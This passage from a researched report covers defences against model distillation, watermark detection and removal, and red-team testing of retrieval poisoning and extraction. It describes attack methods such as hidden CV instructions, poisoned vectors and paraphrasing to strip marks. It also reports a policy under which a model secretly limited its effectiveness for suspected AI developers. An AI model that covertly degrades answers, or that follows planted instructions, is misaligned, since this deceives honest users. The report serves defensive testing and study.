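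The defence runs both copies of the proxy for each token. In the experiments, the teacher had 7 billion parameters and each copy of the proxy had 3 billion, so the defence nearly doubled the computation. The proportional increase would be much smaller for a large commercial model with a proxy of the same size.

Savani and colleagues used a student from a different model family than the proxy. Distillation left the student worse than before, while the teacher was still 70% accurate. Raising the temperature, which makes the teacher's answers more random, had the same effect on the student only when the teacher's accuracy had fallen to 20%.

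But 70% accuracy is a substantial loss for paying customers, since the teacher scored 82% on school mathematics problems at a milder setting. The reasoning can also become unreadable. In one published example, the trace repeats the word "fiber" and includes a statement that the model only handles a type of web request, before the model solves the problem correctly. That example came from a setting with about 71% accuracy. Someone copying the model could easily discard a trace like that.

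Later work also aims to keep reasoning traces readable. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) argues that a defence should be judged on whether the teacher's reasoning stays fluent as well as on the teacher's accuracy. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) alters only a few influential parts of a trace and considers whether a copier would notice. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) rewrites the trace after the model has generated it. This reduced a student's accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a general knowledge test, to about 10%, close to random guessing.

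Javaheri and colleagues found that reinforcement learning can undo this kind of damage. They applied antidistillation sampling at three strengths, which lowered the teacher's accuracy by 10%, 30% and 86% relative to its normal level. All three harmed the students at first. After reinforcement learning, the students from the two milder settings almost caught up with one trained on unaltered traces and did better than one trained by reinforcement learning alone. The damage lasted only at the strongest setting, where the teacher had become nearly useless.

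The student in this test had 0.5 billion parameters, so the result might not hold for larger models. But Javaheri and colleagues knew of no earlier study that had trained the student further with reinforcement learning. The companies most able to run large extraction campaigns would probably add that training. Until the newer methods pass such a test, their results show only that they slow down a copier who stops after fine-tuning.

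### Changing answers for suspected extractors

The NSA, CISA and FBI advise companies to "subtly alter responses for suspected malicious distillation attempts". Altering only suspects' answers would spare most customers the loss of quality. It could also set an extractor back more than a ban would, because a banned extractor knows to open another account, while one who receives slightly worse answers may spend weeks training on them.

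The main objection is the base rate: with the detector in the earlier example, 91% of the people receiving altered answers would be honest. They could complain or use another product if a request failed, but they may put a subtly wrong answer into a program or a research paper. Because the alteration is secret, the provider would also hear few complaints and might never discover how often it had altered honest users' answers.

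Extractors can notice altered answers more easily than ordinary users can. They can send the same question through several accounts and compare the answers, or automatically check answers that contain code or mathematics. The advisory says that the Chinese companies use quality checks to detect defensive countermeasures. The people most likely to accept altered answers are therefore those the provider flagged by mistake.

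Anthropic has already faced a backlash over a similar policy. Its documentation for Fable 5 said the model would identify requests related to building advanced language models and limit its effectiveness without telling the user. Willison's *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* describes a "huge outcry" and quotes the company's apology for making "the wrong tradeoff". Anthropic now visibly sends flagged requests to an older model, Opus 4.8. The change came quickly. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026), written the day after the model's release, includes an update about it dated 11 June.

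That policy concerned what users were asking for, whereas the advisory is about copying, but the harm to an honest user would be the same. A visible switch to a weaker model also limits what an extractor can collect and lets a wrongly flagged customer object. Secretly altering answers is much easier to justify after investigators have linked a group of accounts than after a single automatic alarm.

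### Sharing indicators between companies

An extractor banned by one provider can go to another, so companies share technical indicators such as network addresses and patterns of prompts. Anthropic sends these indicators to other AI developers, cloud providers and the authorities. OpenAI shares them with other providers, and reported its July findings to the Frontier Model Forum and the government. The advisory recommends comparing activity across AI developers, cloud platforms and the services that resell access to several models.

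Sharing can greatly reduce the base-rate problem. Suppose 1,000 accounts use payment details that another provider has linked to a campaign, and 200 of them belong to extractors. The same detector would flag 190 extractors and only 8 honest customers, so 96% of its flags would be right. But a customer wrongly listed by one provider might lose access to several, with no obvious way to find out why.

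Competitors that exchange information also have to consider antitrust law. Sharing a list of fraudulent payment cards has little to do with competition, but discussing prices or jointly refusing to serve a rival could be illegal. In 2014 the US Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of cyber-threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. A 2015 law added an antitrust exemption for such sharing. Its definition of a threat excludes conduct that only violates consumer terms of service, so it is unclear whether the exemption would cover information about someone who pays for an account and trains a model on the answers.

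The White House said in April 2026 that it planned to share information with AI companies about foreign campaigns and help the companies coordinate, according to ASIS International. Clear guidance on what companies may exchange would make this cooperation easier, particularly for smaller providers that can't take the legal risk.

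## Proving that one model was copied from another

A provider whose controls fail to stop extraction may first suspect it when a rival releases a model that seems similar to its own. Account records can show who collected the provider's answers, but not whether anyone trained a model on them. Evidence from the rival's model can help show copying only if it is likely to appear in a copy and unlikely to appear in an independently trained model.

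Suppose that 60% of copied chatbots sometimes claim to be ChatGPT, but 30% of independent ones do too. The claim is weak evidence of copying, because copies are only twice as likely as independent models to make it. A signal that appears in 45% of copies and 0.1% of independent models misses more than half of the copies, but it is much stronger evidence when it does appear, because copies are 450 times as likely to show it.

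### The test and its errors

A formal test starts from the null hypothesis that the suspect model doesn't depend on the provider's outputs. The p-value is the probability of seeing evidence at least this strong if the null hypothesis is true. A provider that alleges copying whenever p is 0.01 or less will wrongly accuse about 1% of the independent models it tests (its false accusation rate).

As with flagged accounts, the probability that a suspect model is a copy depends partly on the base rate, so a p-value of 0.01 doesn't mean that the suspect is 99% likely to be a copy. If 20 of 200 models are copies, a test that catches 65% of copies and wrongly flags 1% of independent models would flag 13 copies and about two independent models. A stricter threshold that catches 45% of copies and wrongly flags 0.1% of independent models would flag nine copies and probably no independent models.

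### Watermarks that pass to the student

Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, introduced a mark that readers can't see but a provider can count. Before the model picks each token, a secret key and the preceding tokens select a random share γ of the vocabulary as "green", and the software makes those tokens slightly more likely. If a text of T tokens contains G green ones, the test statistic is

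z = (G − γT) / √(γ(1 − γ)T)

With γ = 0.25, about 2,500 of 10,000 tokens would be green by chance. If a suspect model's answers contain 2,700 green tokens, z is 4.6 and p is about two in a million.

A student trained on watermarked answers becomes slightly more likely to produce the same green tokens. Researchers call such a watermark radioactive. In *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama-1-7B on 100,000 instructions and answers from Llama-2-chat-7B and varied the share that was watermarked. The table gives the share at which they could detect copying with p below 0.00001.

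| What the provider has | Marked share of the training data |
| --- | --- |
| A record of the answers it gave the copier, and the suspect's weights or API | 1%, the smallest share tested |
| The suspect's weights only | 5% |
| The suspect's API only | about 10% |

The API test scored 600,000 tokens, which took roughly 10,000 queries.

To bring out the faint signal, the tester prompts the suspect model with watermarked text, but any model may repeat phrases from its prompt, and counting those phrases can lead to false accusations. When Sander and colleagues counted them, models that had never trained on watermarked text had an average p-value below 10⁻³⁰. Excluding the repeats raised the average to 0.42, close to the 0.5 expected for such models. *WoE Wrote It?* (2026) tested a different watermark and found that students distilled from an unwatermarked teacher were falsely accused slightly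 more often than the 1% target, so it recommends using such students to calibrate the test.

Favouring green tokens can make answers worse, so newer watermarks change only the source of randomness. In the method behind *TextSeal* (Sander, Chang and colleagues, 2026), the key and the preceding tokens determine a number R_v between 0 and 1 for each candidate token v. The software then picks the token with the highest R_v^(1/p_v), where p_v is the model's probability for that token. Averaged over all keys, each token's chance of being picked is still p_v.

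Suppose "big" and "large" each have a probability of 0.5, and the key assigns them the numbers 0.3 and 0.9. Their scores are 0.3² = 0.09 and 0.9² = 0.81, so the software picks "large". It makes the same choice whenever the same tokens come before, and a student model can learn that pattern. TextSeal alternates between two keys so that answers still vary.

Anthropic may soon be able to run such tests on suspected copies of Claude. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains that new Claude models will use a version of SynthID-Text, a Google DeepMind watermark, to comply with the EU's AI Act. The watermark also covers text from the API, but it is sparser in code, where often only one token fits. Programming was one of the skills that the companies accused of copying Claude wanted most.

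A watermark is also harder to detect in a student model when its key uses more preceding tokens, because the student rarely sees the same long sequence twice. In *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-7B on 200,000 watermarked answers and scored its output in groups of a million tokens. With two preceding tokens, the green-list watermark was detectable (p ≈ 10⁻²³) but SynthID-Text was not (p = 0.58). With three, neither was detectable. Anthropic says only that its key uses "a few words that come before", so counting tokens might not reveal a copy of Claude.

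### Comparing the real key with decoys

Chang, Elsahar and colleagues (2026), in *Watermark Basins*, describe a test, WM-Basin, that doesn't need exact sequences to recur. It works from the suspect's text alone:

1. The provider's model answers a set of prompts with the real key, and again with each of 999 decoy keys that the provider has never used in its service.
2. For each key, the provider calculates the average gradient of the answers on a small separate model. This is the change in the small model's weights that would make those answers more likely.
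3. The provider does the same with the suspect's answers to other prompts.
4. It removes the directions that are common in the gradients of unrelated models, because these reflect the task and the writing style.
5. It ranks the 1,000 keys by the cosine similarity between their gradients and the suspect's.

The p-value is

p = (1 + number of decoys that score at least as high as the real key) / 1,000

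If the suspect's text is independent of the real key, that key is equally likely to take any rank among the 1,000 random keys, so the test's design determines the false accusation rate. The smallest possible p-value is 0.001, and a provider that wants stronger evidence needs more decoys.

For each watermark setting, Chang and colleagues trained 1,200 student models from 24 base models on a DeepSeek model's reasoning about mathematics problems. At a false accusation rate of 0.1%, WM-Basin detected 79% of the students when the key used the shortest stretch of text and 45% when it used the longest. Token counting detected 29% and 1.3% in the same two settings. Most of the students that WM-Basin missed had failed to learn the mathematics.

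However, the test needs a lot of marked data. With the longest stretch, it did no better than chance when 10% or less of the training traces were marked, and it detected more than 90% of copies only when at least 75% were marked. Sander and colleagues needed far less marked data, but their student models trained on 100,000 examples instead of 1,900, and their watermark changed the token probabilities.

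### What removes the mark

A copier can alter the training data or keep training the finished student. The table shows the percentage of copies that WM-Basin caught at a false accusation rate of 1%. Chance alone would give 1%. The reinforcement learning and paraphrase rows are each based on 20 or fewer students.

| Change | Shortest stretch | Longest stretch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 100 | 95 |
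| Weights stored in 8 bits | 100 | 99 |
| Reinforcement learning on mathematics | 100 | 93 |
| More fine-tuning, multilingual mathematics | 16 | 4 |
| More fine-tuning, code and science | 1 | 1 |
| Mild paraphrase of the training traces | 100 | 70 |
| Moderate paraphrase of the training traces | 0 | 0 |

Compression and reinforcement learning barely affected detection, but ordinary fine-tuning on unmarked text could hide the mark completely. It did little harm to the students' performance. After fine-tuning on code and science, they scored 1 to 5 points higher on school mathematics and 1 to 4 points lower on a harder test. A developer might well fine-tune a model this way without trying to hide anything.

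Paraphrasing affected student models' scores differently in the two studies. In Pan and colleagues' tests, it lowered scores on a chatbot benchmark by 15–32%. In Chang and colleagues' tests, it raised scores on school mathematics from 68–69% to above 77%. Pan and colleagues paraphrased with Dipper, an older tool, while Chang and colleagues used a Qwen model, which may have improved the reasoning as it rewrote it.

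Pan and colleagues also counteracted the watermark in student models that had already been trained, with little loss of quality. Their figures suggest that some of the watermark remained, although they call the removal thorough. In one green-list test, the p-value was 0.099 with 10,000 tokens, 0.034 with 20,000 and 0.012 with 30,000. If the trend continued, it would be about 0.00002 with 100,000 tokens, so a provider that tested enough text could still detect the copy.

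Using several teachers weakens each teacher's watermark. When half of the training answers came from a teacher with a green-list watermark and half from one with SynthID-Text, the p-value for the green-list watermark rose from 4 × 10⁻²⁸ to 6 × 10⁻⁹, and the p-value for SynthID-Text rose from 7 × 10⁻¹¹ to 0.003. This could matter in practice because the US agencies' advisory lists models from several American companies in its entry on DeepSeek.

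Providers can try to make the mark easier for students to learn. Xu, Robey and colleagues (2026), in *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*, adapted antidistillation sampling to favour green tokens that a proxy student already considers likely. At the same teacher accuracy on school mathematics, this lowered p from 0.09 to 0.01, which is still modest evidence. They use a cautious formula,

p = exp(−2n(g − γ)²)

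where n is the number of tokens and g is the green share. For the earlier example of 2,700 green tokens in 10,000, it gives 0.0003 instead of two in a million.

### Marks in embeddings

An embedding service returns no text, so its provider has to mark the vectors. Peng and colleagues proposed the first such watermark, EmbMarker, in *Are You Copying My Model?* (2023). The provider secretly chooses a set of trigger words and a target vector e_t. A text with ordinary vector e then receives

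e′ = norm((1 − λ)e + λe_t)

where norm rescales the result to length 1. The weight λ grows with the number of trigger words and reaches 1 at a set maximum. If the maximum is four, one trigger gives λ = 0.25. With e = (1, 0) and e_t = (0, 1), the service returns about (0.95, 0.32).

An encoder trained on these vectors learns the same shift. To check a suspect model, the provider sends it texts with and without triggers and compares the two groups' average similarity to e_t. Suppose the average is 0.04 higher for the trigger texts, and individual similarities have a standard deviation of 0.1. With 250 texts in each group, z is about 4.5 and p is about four in a million, so even a small shift can be strong evidence of copying.

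The mark makes search less accurate for texts that contain triggers. In the example, a query with a similarity of 0.80 to the original vector and 0 to the target would have a similarity of 0.76 to the marked vector. A document at 0.78 would then rank above the marked text. Two unrelated texts with two triggers each would have a similarity of 0.5. The provider therefore has to choose the trigger words carefully. *Watermarks for Embeddings-as-a-Service Large Language Models* (2025) explains that very common triggers distort too many vectors, while rare ones may not pass the mark to the copy.

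EmbMarker fails if the copier can work out the target vector. *WARDEN* (2024) presents an attack and claims that it makes any system using EmbMarker vulnerable. According to the survey *Watermarking Techniques for Large Language Models* (2024), the attack compares the service's vectors with those of a standard encoder, looks for pairs of texts whose distances differ suspiciously between the two, and neutralises the mark in them. WARDEN counters this by using several target vectors, which are harder to recover than one.

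*WET* (2024) points out that WARDEN depends on trigger words, which a copier might remove by paraphrasing the texts before sending them. WET instead applies a secret linear transformation to every vector. The provider can reverse this transformation on a suspect's vectors and check whether the results match its own unmarked embeddings. The transformation changes similarity scores throughout the collection unless it preserves angles, as a rotation does. *Your Semantic-Independent Watermark is Fragile* (2024) later described another attack, on watermarks that don't depend on a text's meaning.

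### Tests that need no mark

Many suspected copies were trained on answers that carried no watermark. *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation* (2025) proposes two measures for such cases. To measure response similarity, another language model scores how closely the suspected copy's answers resemble those of a reference model. To measure identity consistency, the tester presses the suspected copy with repeated prompts and records any contradictions about its identity, such as naming the wrong company as its developer.

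Anyone with API access can use these measures, but a high score doesn't show how often models that weren't copied would score as high. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) calls methods based on output similarity "not always reliable" and argues for tests with exact p-values. More detailed comparisons have the same limitation. *Bounded Behavioral Indistinguishability for Black-Box LLM Distillation* (2026) measures the similarity of answers' embeddings, agreement on refusals, and whether a judge can pick out the teacher's answer. These measurements don't show how the student came to resemble its teacher.

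Chen and Du (2026), in *Poster*, calibrate their similarity test by training models whose history they know. They train some on the teacher's reasoning and others only on reference answers. They then measure how well each model, including the suspect, predicts the teacher's reasoning, and check which group the suspect resembles. With Qwen2.5-7B as the teacher and Llama-3.2-3B as the student, the test detected every copy at a significance level of 0.02.

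That result is preliminary and covers only one pair of models. The comparison also favoured the test, because the independent models had never trained on reasoning traces. The test may partly have detected training on reasoning of any kind. A harder test would include student models trained from a different teacher.

### Resemblance without copying

Two models can be similar even if neither was copied from the other. Web pages now contain many chatbot answers, so a model trained on those pages may call itself ChatGPT even if its developer never sent OpenAI a query. Developers also train models on the same encyclopaedias, textbooks and public code, so the models can share facts, phrases and even mistakes. Two models fine-tuned from the same open model will also resemble each other. Even if one model was copied from the other, similarity alone doesn't show which came first.

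A fair comparison includes other models similar to the suspect in age, size and training data. If the suspect resembles the teacher no more than these models do, the resemblance is weak evidence of copying. Suitable models are hard to find because developers rarely publish their full training data, and some of the comparison models may be copies themselves.

A secret key avoids most of these problems, since learning from the same facts or textbooks would not bias an independent model toward one random key over another. But marked text can reach a developer indirectly. Sander and colleagues note that crowd workers hired to write training examples sometimes use ChatGPT, and a developer might also download a public dataset that contains a provider's answers. As more providers mark their text, more marked text will end up in ordinary web data. A very small p-value can therefore show that a provider's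 text influenced a model, but not who collected the text or whether they broke a contract.

A negative result doesn't prove that a model wasn't copied either, because a provider that tests the wrong skill could miss nearly every copy. Chang and colleagues tested WM-Basin on student models that had copied mathematical reasoning. With the longest stretch of text and a false accusation rate of 1%, it detected 83% of the students when they were tested on similar mathematics problems, 4% on programming tasks and 1% on ordinary chat.

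## How providers test their own systems

Published results are a poor guide to how well a particular product would resist an attack, because so much depends on its documents, its settings and the skill that someone wants to copy. A provider can find out by attacking a copy of its own system. The procedure is much the same for planted passages and for extraction:

1. Write down what the attacker wants, what they can see and change, and what counts as success.
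2. Fix a budget, such as ten planted documents or 100,000 queries, before seeing any results.
3. Build an isolated copy of the system and fill it with synthetic data.
4. Measure the attack without the defence, next to a control that lacks the attack's key ingredient.
5. Turn on the defence and measure again.
6. Tell the attackers how the defence works and let them respond.
7. Report the attack's success together with the cost and the effect on ordinary users.

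Everyone who owns part of the system has to agree to the test in writing before it starts. A company may own its documents but rent the vector database and buy embeddings from someone else, and either supplier could mistake a burst of crafted requests for a real attack. The agreement should also name someone who can stop the test, and it should set a date for deleting the planted documents and any copied models.

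Nie and colleagues specify what their attacker can do and know, so operators can judge whether the results apply to the attackers they expect. Test teams could describe their own attackers the same way. The attacker can add or modify a few documents but can't alter any of the models or choose users' questions. In the main setting, the attacker has open models of the same type as the target's reranker. In a weaker setting, the attacker can only request the reranker's scores. In both settings, the attacker doesn't know the target's weights or exactly how it cuts documents into chunks.

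### A test of planted passages

Suppose a company sells network equipment and runs a support assistant that searches its manuals and a public user forum. It wants to know whether a stranger could use forum posts to make the assistant give wrong instructions. The attacker can publish ten posts and has downloaded the open encoder that the assistant uses, but doesn't know the chunk size.

The test team copies the whole pipeline and fills it with manuals and posts about invented products. This keeps real customers' data out of the test. It also stops the language model from answering from memory, because such answers could hide a successful attack on the search. The team writes 1,000 questions on ten topics, gives the attackers 500 to use when writing their posts, and keeps the other 500 hidden until the final measurement. The attackers' false claims are harmless, such as the wrong colour for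 a status light.

The control uses unoptimised versions of the same ten posts, which make the same false claims in plain words and include ordinary text to match the length of the optimised posts. Without this control, the company might blame its encoder for a weakness that anyone could exploit by posting a lie. Pathmanathan and colleagues isolated the attack's effect differently. For each of 512 queries, they picked three documents at random, treated them as irrelevant, and measured whether added text made the search return them. A random document would rarely appear without the added text, but a forum post about the right product might, so the company has to measure how often it does.

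The table shows invented results for this test, as the percentage of hidden questions on which the assistant repeats a false claim.

| Planted posts | Defence off | Defence on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1 | 1 |
| Plain | 8 | 7 |
| Optimised | 34 | 9 |
| Optimised against the defence | – | 25 |

Without the defence, optimisation adds 26 percentage points to the success rate of plain posts. The defence appears to remove nearly all of that gain, but attackers who know about it still gain 18 points. The 7% success rate of plain posts is a separate problem that moderating the forum might solve, but a defence that looks for unusual vectors won't.

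The team should also record how far each planted post gets: into the search results, past the reranker, into the prompt or into the answer. If the attack fails, this shows which step stopped it. The team should count refusals separately, because some attackers only want to stop the system from answering.

The copy has to use the same settings as the real product. Nie and colleagues found that a reranker reliably promoted a chunk only if it kept at least 70% of its document's similarity to the question. Documents from the older attacks typically kept far less than that at a chunk size of 128, but about 70% at 512. A company that tested the smaller size but used the larger one could badly underestimate its risk.

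Finally, the team runs ordinary questions through the defended system without planted posts and measures accuracy, delay and computing power used. Pathmanathan and colleagues measured usefulness as the share of queries that returned at least one relevant document. That measure can miss damage, since a query still counts as a success if the defence removes all but one of several relevant documents.

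### A test of extraction

Suppose a provider wants to know how much of its model's programming skill a customer could copy. The attackers have ordinary accounts, see only the text of the model's answers, and can send 100,000 queries. They train an open model as the student and keep its weights inside the test environment.

The student would probably improve with any good programming data, so its total improvement overstates what it learned from the provider's model. The control is the same student trained on public data, ideally solutions to the same problems written by people, with the same amount of text and computation. Only the added gain counts as extracted:

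extracted gain = score after training on the model's answers − score after training on public data

For example, the student scores 40 before training, 52 after training on public data and 61 after training on the provider's answers. With a defence that shortens the answers, it scores 58. The extracted gain is the 9 points between 52 and 61, and the defence removes a third of it. Without the public-data control, the gain would seem to be 21 points, including 12 that anyone could have got from public data, and the defence would seem to remove only 14% of it. If public data had raised the score to 60 instead, the extracted gain would have been 1 point, and the provider would have little reason to make its answers worse for everyone.

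The comparison is fair only if the team trains both student models with the same methods. If the attackers add reinforcement learning, as a serious copier probably would, the control student needs it too. The team also has to keep the provider's answers out of the public data, for instance by using solutions published before the model's release.

Training the same student model twice can give different scores, so the team should repeat each run with several random seeds. If scores vary with a standard deviation of 2 points, the difference between two averages of three runs has a standard error of about 1.6 points, and a 3-point effect could easily be due to chance. With averages of ten runs, the standard error falls to about 0.9 points.

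The Alan Turing Institute's *Model Extraction Defence Testing* warns that skilled attackers may need 10 to 50 times fewer queries than the designers of a fixed defence expect. The institute doesn't tie this range to a particular experiment, but it's a good reason to test several query budgets. A provider that sets its quota on the assumption that copying takes 100,000 queries should also test how much a student model can learn from 10,000 and 2,000.

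To test its monitoring, the provider can spread simulated extraction queries over many accounts and mix them with simulated traffic from honest customers. It then trains the student model, which is the attacker's copy, only on the answers collected before it blocked the accounts. The resulting drop in the student's skill is a more informative measure of detection than the number of closed accounts. The provider also counts the simulated honest customers who lost access.

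A copy that scores badly can still be useful to an attacker. RAND's *Model Extraction* points out that attackers can practise on a copy to find weaknesses before they attack the original. To measure this risk, the team can look for inputs that make the student fail and check how many also make the provider's model fail. The student trained on public data is again the control, because some weaknesses are common to many models.

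### Giving the attacker a fair chance

Almost any defence looks good against a weak attack. If an attack succeeds on only 5% of questions without the defence, the defence can't reduce that rate by more than 5 points, and a rate of 1% or 2% with the defence is little evidence that it works.

In tests by Pathmanathan and colleagues, a perplexity filter and a defence that paraphrases documents before the search both worked against passages built from gradients but failed against readable ones. A provider that tested only with passages built from gradients would conclude that both defences were effective.

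Ben-Tov and Sharif found that corpus poisoning researchers still mostly use weaker search methods than jailbreak researchers, although the underlying search problem is the same. (Jailbreaks are prompts that make chatbots break their own rules.) They also warned that common jailbreak benchmarks leave out newer methods and so risk "a false sense of security".

An adaptive attacker should get the defence's code and settings, and be free to run the defence as often as the budget allows. They can then add the defence's score to their search objective, so that the search favours text the defence would accept. They should not see the hidden questions. The provider leaves the defence unchanged during this stage. If the provider later changes the defence in response to the results, it needs another round with new hidden questions, because it has tuned the defence to the old ones.

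Two checks help show whether the attackers did their job well. First, the team can run the adapted attack with the defence switched off. If it fails even then, the attackers may have built a bad attack. Second, the team can double the amount of computation used in the search. If the success rate rises a lot, the first result understated the danger.

Arguing that an attacker would struggle to adapt to a defence is weaker evidence than testing whether one can. Pathmanathan and colleagues argue that an attacker could beat RAGPart, their defence that averages fragments, only by planting fragments with unusually long vectors, which an operator could detect. This is plausible, but a provider considering RAGPart would still want someone to try to beat it.

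### How much a clean result proves

Suppose an attack fails in all 500 trials. Its true success rate could still be above zero, because rare successes may not appear in a sample of that size. If the true rate is p and the trials are independent, the probability of seeing no success is (1 − p)⁵⁰⁰. To find the highest rate that remains plausible at 95% confidence, set this equal to 5%:

(1 − p)⁵⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/500) ≈ 0.006

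The attack's true success rate could therefore still be as high as about 0.6%. When no attempt succeeds, this upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials, so a provider that wants to lower it to 0.1% needs about 3,000 trials without a success.

A rate of 0.6% may be too high if the attacker can retry. With 100 independent attempts, they would have a 45% chance of at least one success, and with 500 attempts a 95% chance. Small rates are also easy to miss. If the true rate were 0.2%, the figure OpenAI reported for its updated safeguards, a 500-trial test would find no successes 37% of the time.

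The calculation assumes independent trials, but test sets often contain several versions of the same question. Suppose the 500 trials are 50 questions with ten wordings each. If all ten wordings of a question tend to succeed or fail together, the test is closer to 50 trials than 500, and the limit rises from 0.6% to about 5.8%. Rewording questions still shows whether an attack depends on exact phrasing, but it doesn't replace new questions.

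An average can also hide a topic on which the attack works well. Suppose a test asks 50 questions on each of ten topics, and a planted post changes 20 of the 500 answers, or 4%. If all 20 changed answers concern password resets, the attack works on 40% of the questions about that topic, which may be the only one the attacker cares about.

The highest of ten measured rates will usually be partly luck. If the true rate were 4% on every topic, there would be a 39% chance that at least one topic showed a rate of 10% or more. A rate of 40% is far too high to explain this way. For a less extreme result, the team can write new questions on the suspicious topic and repeat the test. It should also use more questions on topics where a wrong answer would do the most harm, because the true rate could be nearly 6% even if no attack succeeds in 50 questions.

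For the support assistant, a useful report might read: "An attacker with ten forum posts, the encoder's weights and full knowledge of the defence changed 25% of answers to unseen questions (95% confidence interval 21% to 29%). Plain posts changed 7%." It would also give the rate for the worst topic, the loss of accuracy on ordinary questions and the added delay.

### What OWASP, MITRE and NIST provide

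Providers can use a published list of threats. OWASP, a non-profit known for ranking software security risks, released the current edition of its top ten for language-model applications on 3 August 2026 (OWASP, 2026). "Vector and Embedding Weaknesses" dropped from eighth place to ninth. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) reports that the entry's scope has not changed.

OWASP's *LLM08:2025 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses*, from the previous edition, covers poisoning, embedding inversion and leaks between customers who share a database. It recommends that operators restrict access to each part of the database, accept data only from trusted sources, review combined datasets, and keep retrieval logs that nobody can alter. The 2025 edition covers copying a language model through its API separately, under "Unbounded Consumption".

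The entry's low rank isn't a good reason to skip the tests. Invicti explains that three-quarters of each ranking came from a vote among practitioners and the rest from recorded incidents. OWASP took the incidents from public vulnerability databases, which may never receive a report of a search that someone has quietly distorted. The ranking also covers many applications that don't use embeddings.

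MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. Three of its entries closely match the tests above. *Gather RAG-Indexed Targets* describes how an attacker works out which sources a system searches, by reading public documentation or using the system. *RAG Poisoning* describes planting false information or malicious instructions in those sources. *Extract AI Model* describes collecting a model's answers and training a copy on them. The first entry suggests an extra step in testing the support assistant, in which someone without inside knowledge tries to discover that it searches the forum.

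ATLAS also grades the evidence for each technique. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) defines "feasible" as shown to work in research, "demonstrated" as shown to work in an exercise on a realistic system, and "realized" as used in a real incident. PromptRiskDB, an independent site that republishes ATLAS data, lists RAG poisoning as demonstrated, with no connected defences, and extraction as realized, with three connected defences. A team testing retrieval may therefore have to choose its defences from the research literature.

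NIST, the US standards institute, publishes a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning that gives testers a common vocabulary. Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained* lists NIST's four main categories as evasion, poisoning, privacy and abuse, a grouping from the January 2024 edition. The March 2025 edition, which replaced it, organises attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, among other things. A team has to settle these details in the first step of a test. NIST treats model extraction as a privacy attack, so a provider that looks for it only under theft or misuse could miss it.

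The three organisations' lists work best together. ATLAS helps a team choose realistic attacks, NIST's terms help it describe the attacker precisely, and OWASP's entry gives it security controls to test. But the lists don't specify how many trials to run, what to use as an experimental control or what success rate to accept. For more specific tests, OWASP's *AI Testing Guide* has separate chapters on embedding manipulation, model extraction and inversion. Srivastava, in *OWASP AI Testing Guide (AITG)*, dates the guide's first full version to November 2025.

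### What shared tools and benchmarks leave out

Shared tools save a test team from rebuilding published attacks. *TROPT*, Ben-Tov and Sharif's framework, includes more than 40 ready-made attacks and other text searches, built from over 15 search methods and over 15 objectives. The team can change one part and keep the rest fixed, for example to compare a search that uses gradients with one that only sends queries. Ben-Tov and Sharif also run public leaderboards, but these rank methods for jailbreaking chatbots, so a high rank doesn't show that a method is the best choice against an encoder.

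SnailSploit's *Volume III*, an online handbook of attack techniques, mentions a retrieval benchmark of 13 poisoning methods and seven defences, in which none of the defences gave robust protection. For extraction, the Turing Institute says there are too few public benchmarks to compare defences objectively across different models and threats. A provider can still compare two defences on its own model if it keeps the student, the budget and the control the same.

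Most shared tests start with clean text and end with a ranking or an answer, but a deployed product has other parts that can fail, such as the software that extracts text from files. OWASP gives the example of a job applicant who hides instructions in a CV as white text on a white background. A recruiter can't see them, but the software may extract them and pass them to the language model. A benchmark that supplies ready-made passages can't detect this weakness, so the team should test the product with real PDF and word-processor files.

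Permissions need a separate test. In a database that several customers share, the team can give one test customer a document with a unique made-up phrase, then search for that phrase from another customer's account. If the search returns any part of the document, the system fails the test, even if its average scores are good. The team should repeat the search after deleting the document and after rebuilding the index, because old copies can survive in caches and backups.

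The database software may be the easiest part of the system to attack. SnailSploit reports that Qdrant and ChromaDB, two popular vector databases, don't require a login by default. It also describes a demonstration by the security company Snyk in which 274,944 poisoned vectors redirected every query. Operators who test their systems against optimised passages should also test whether someone on the network can write to the database without authorisation.
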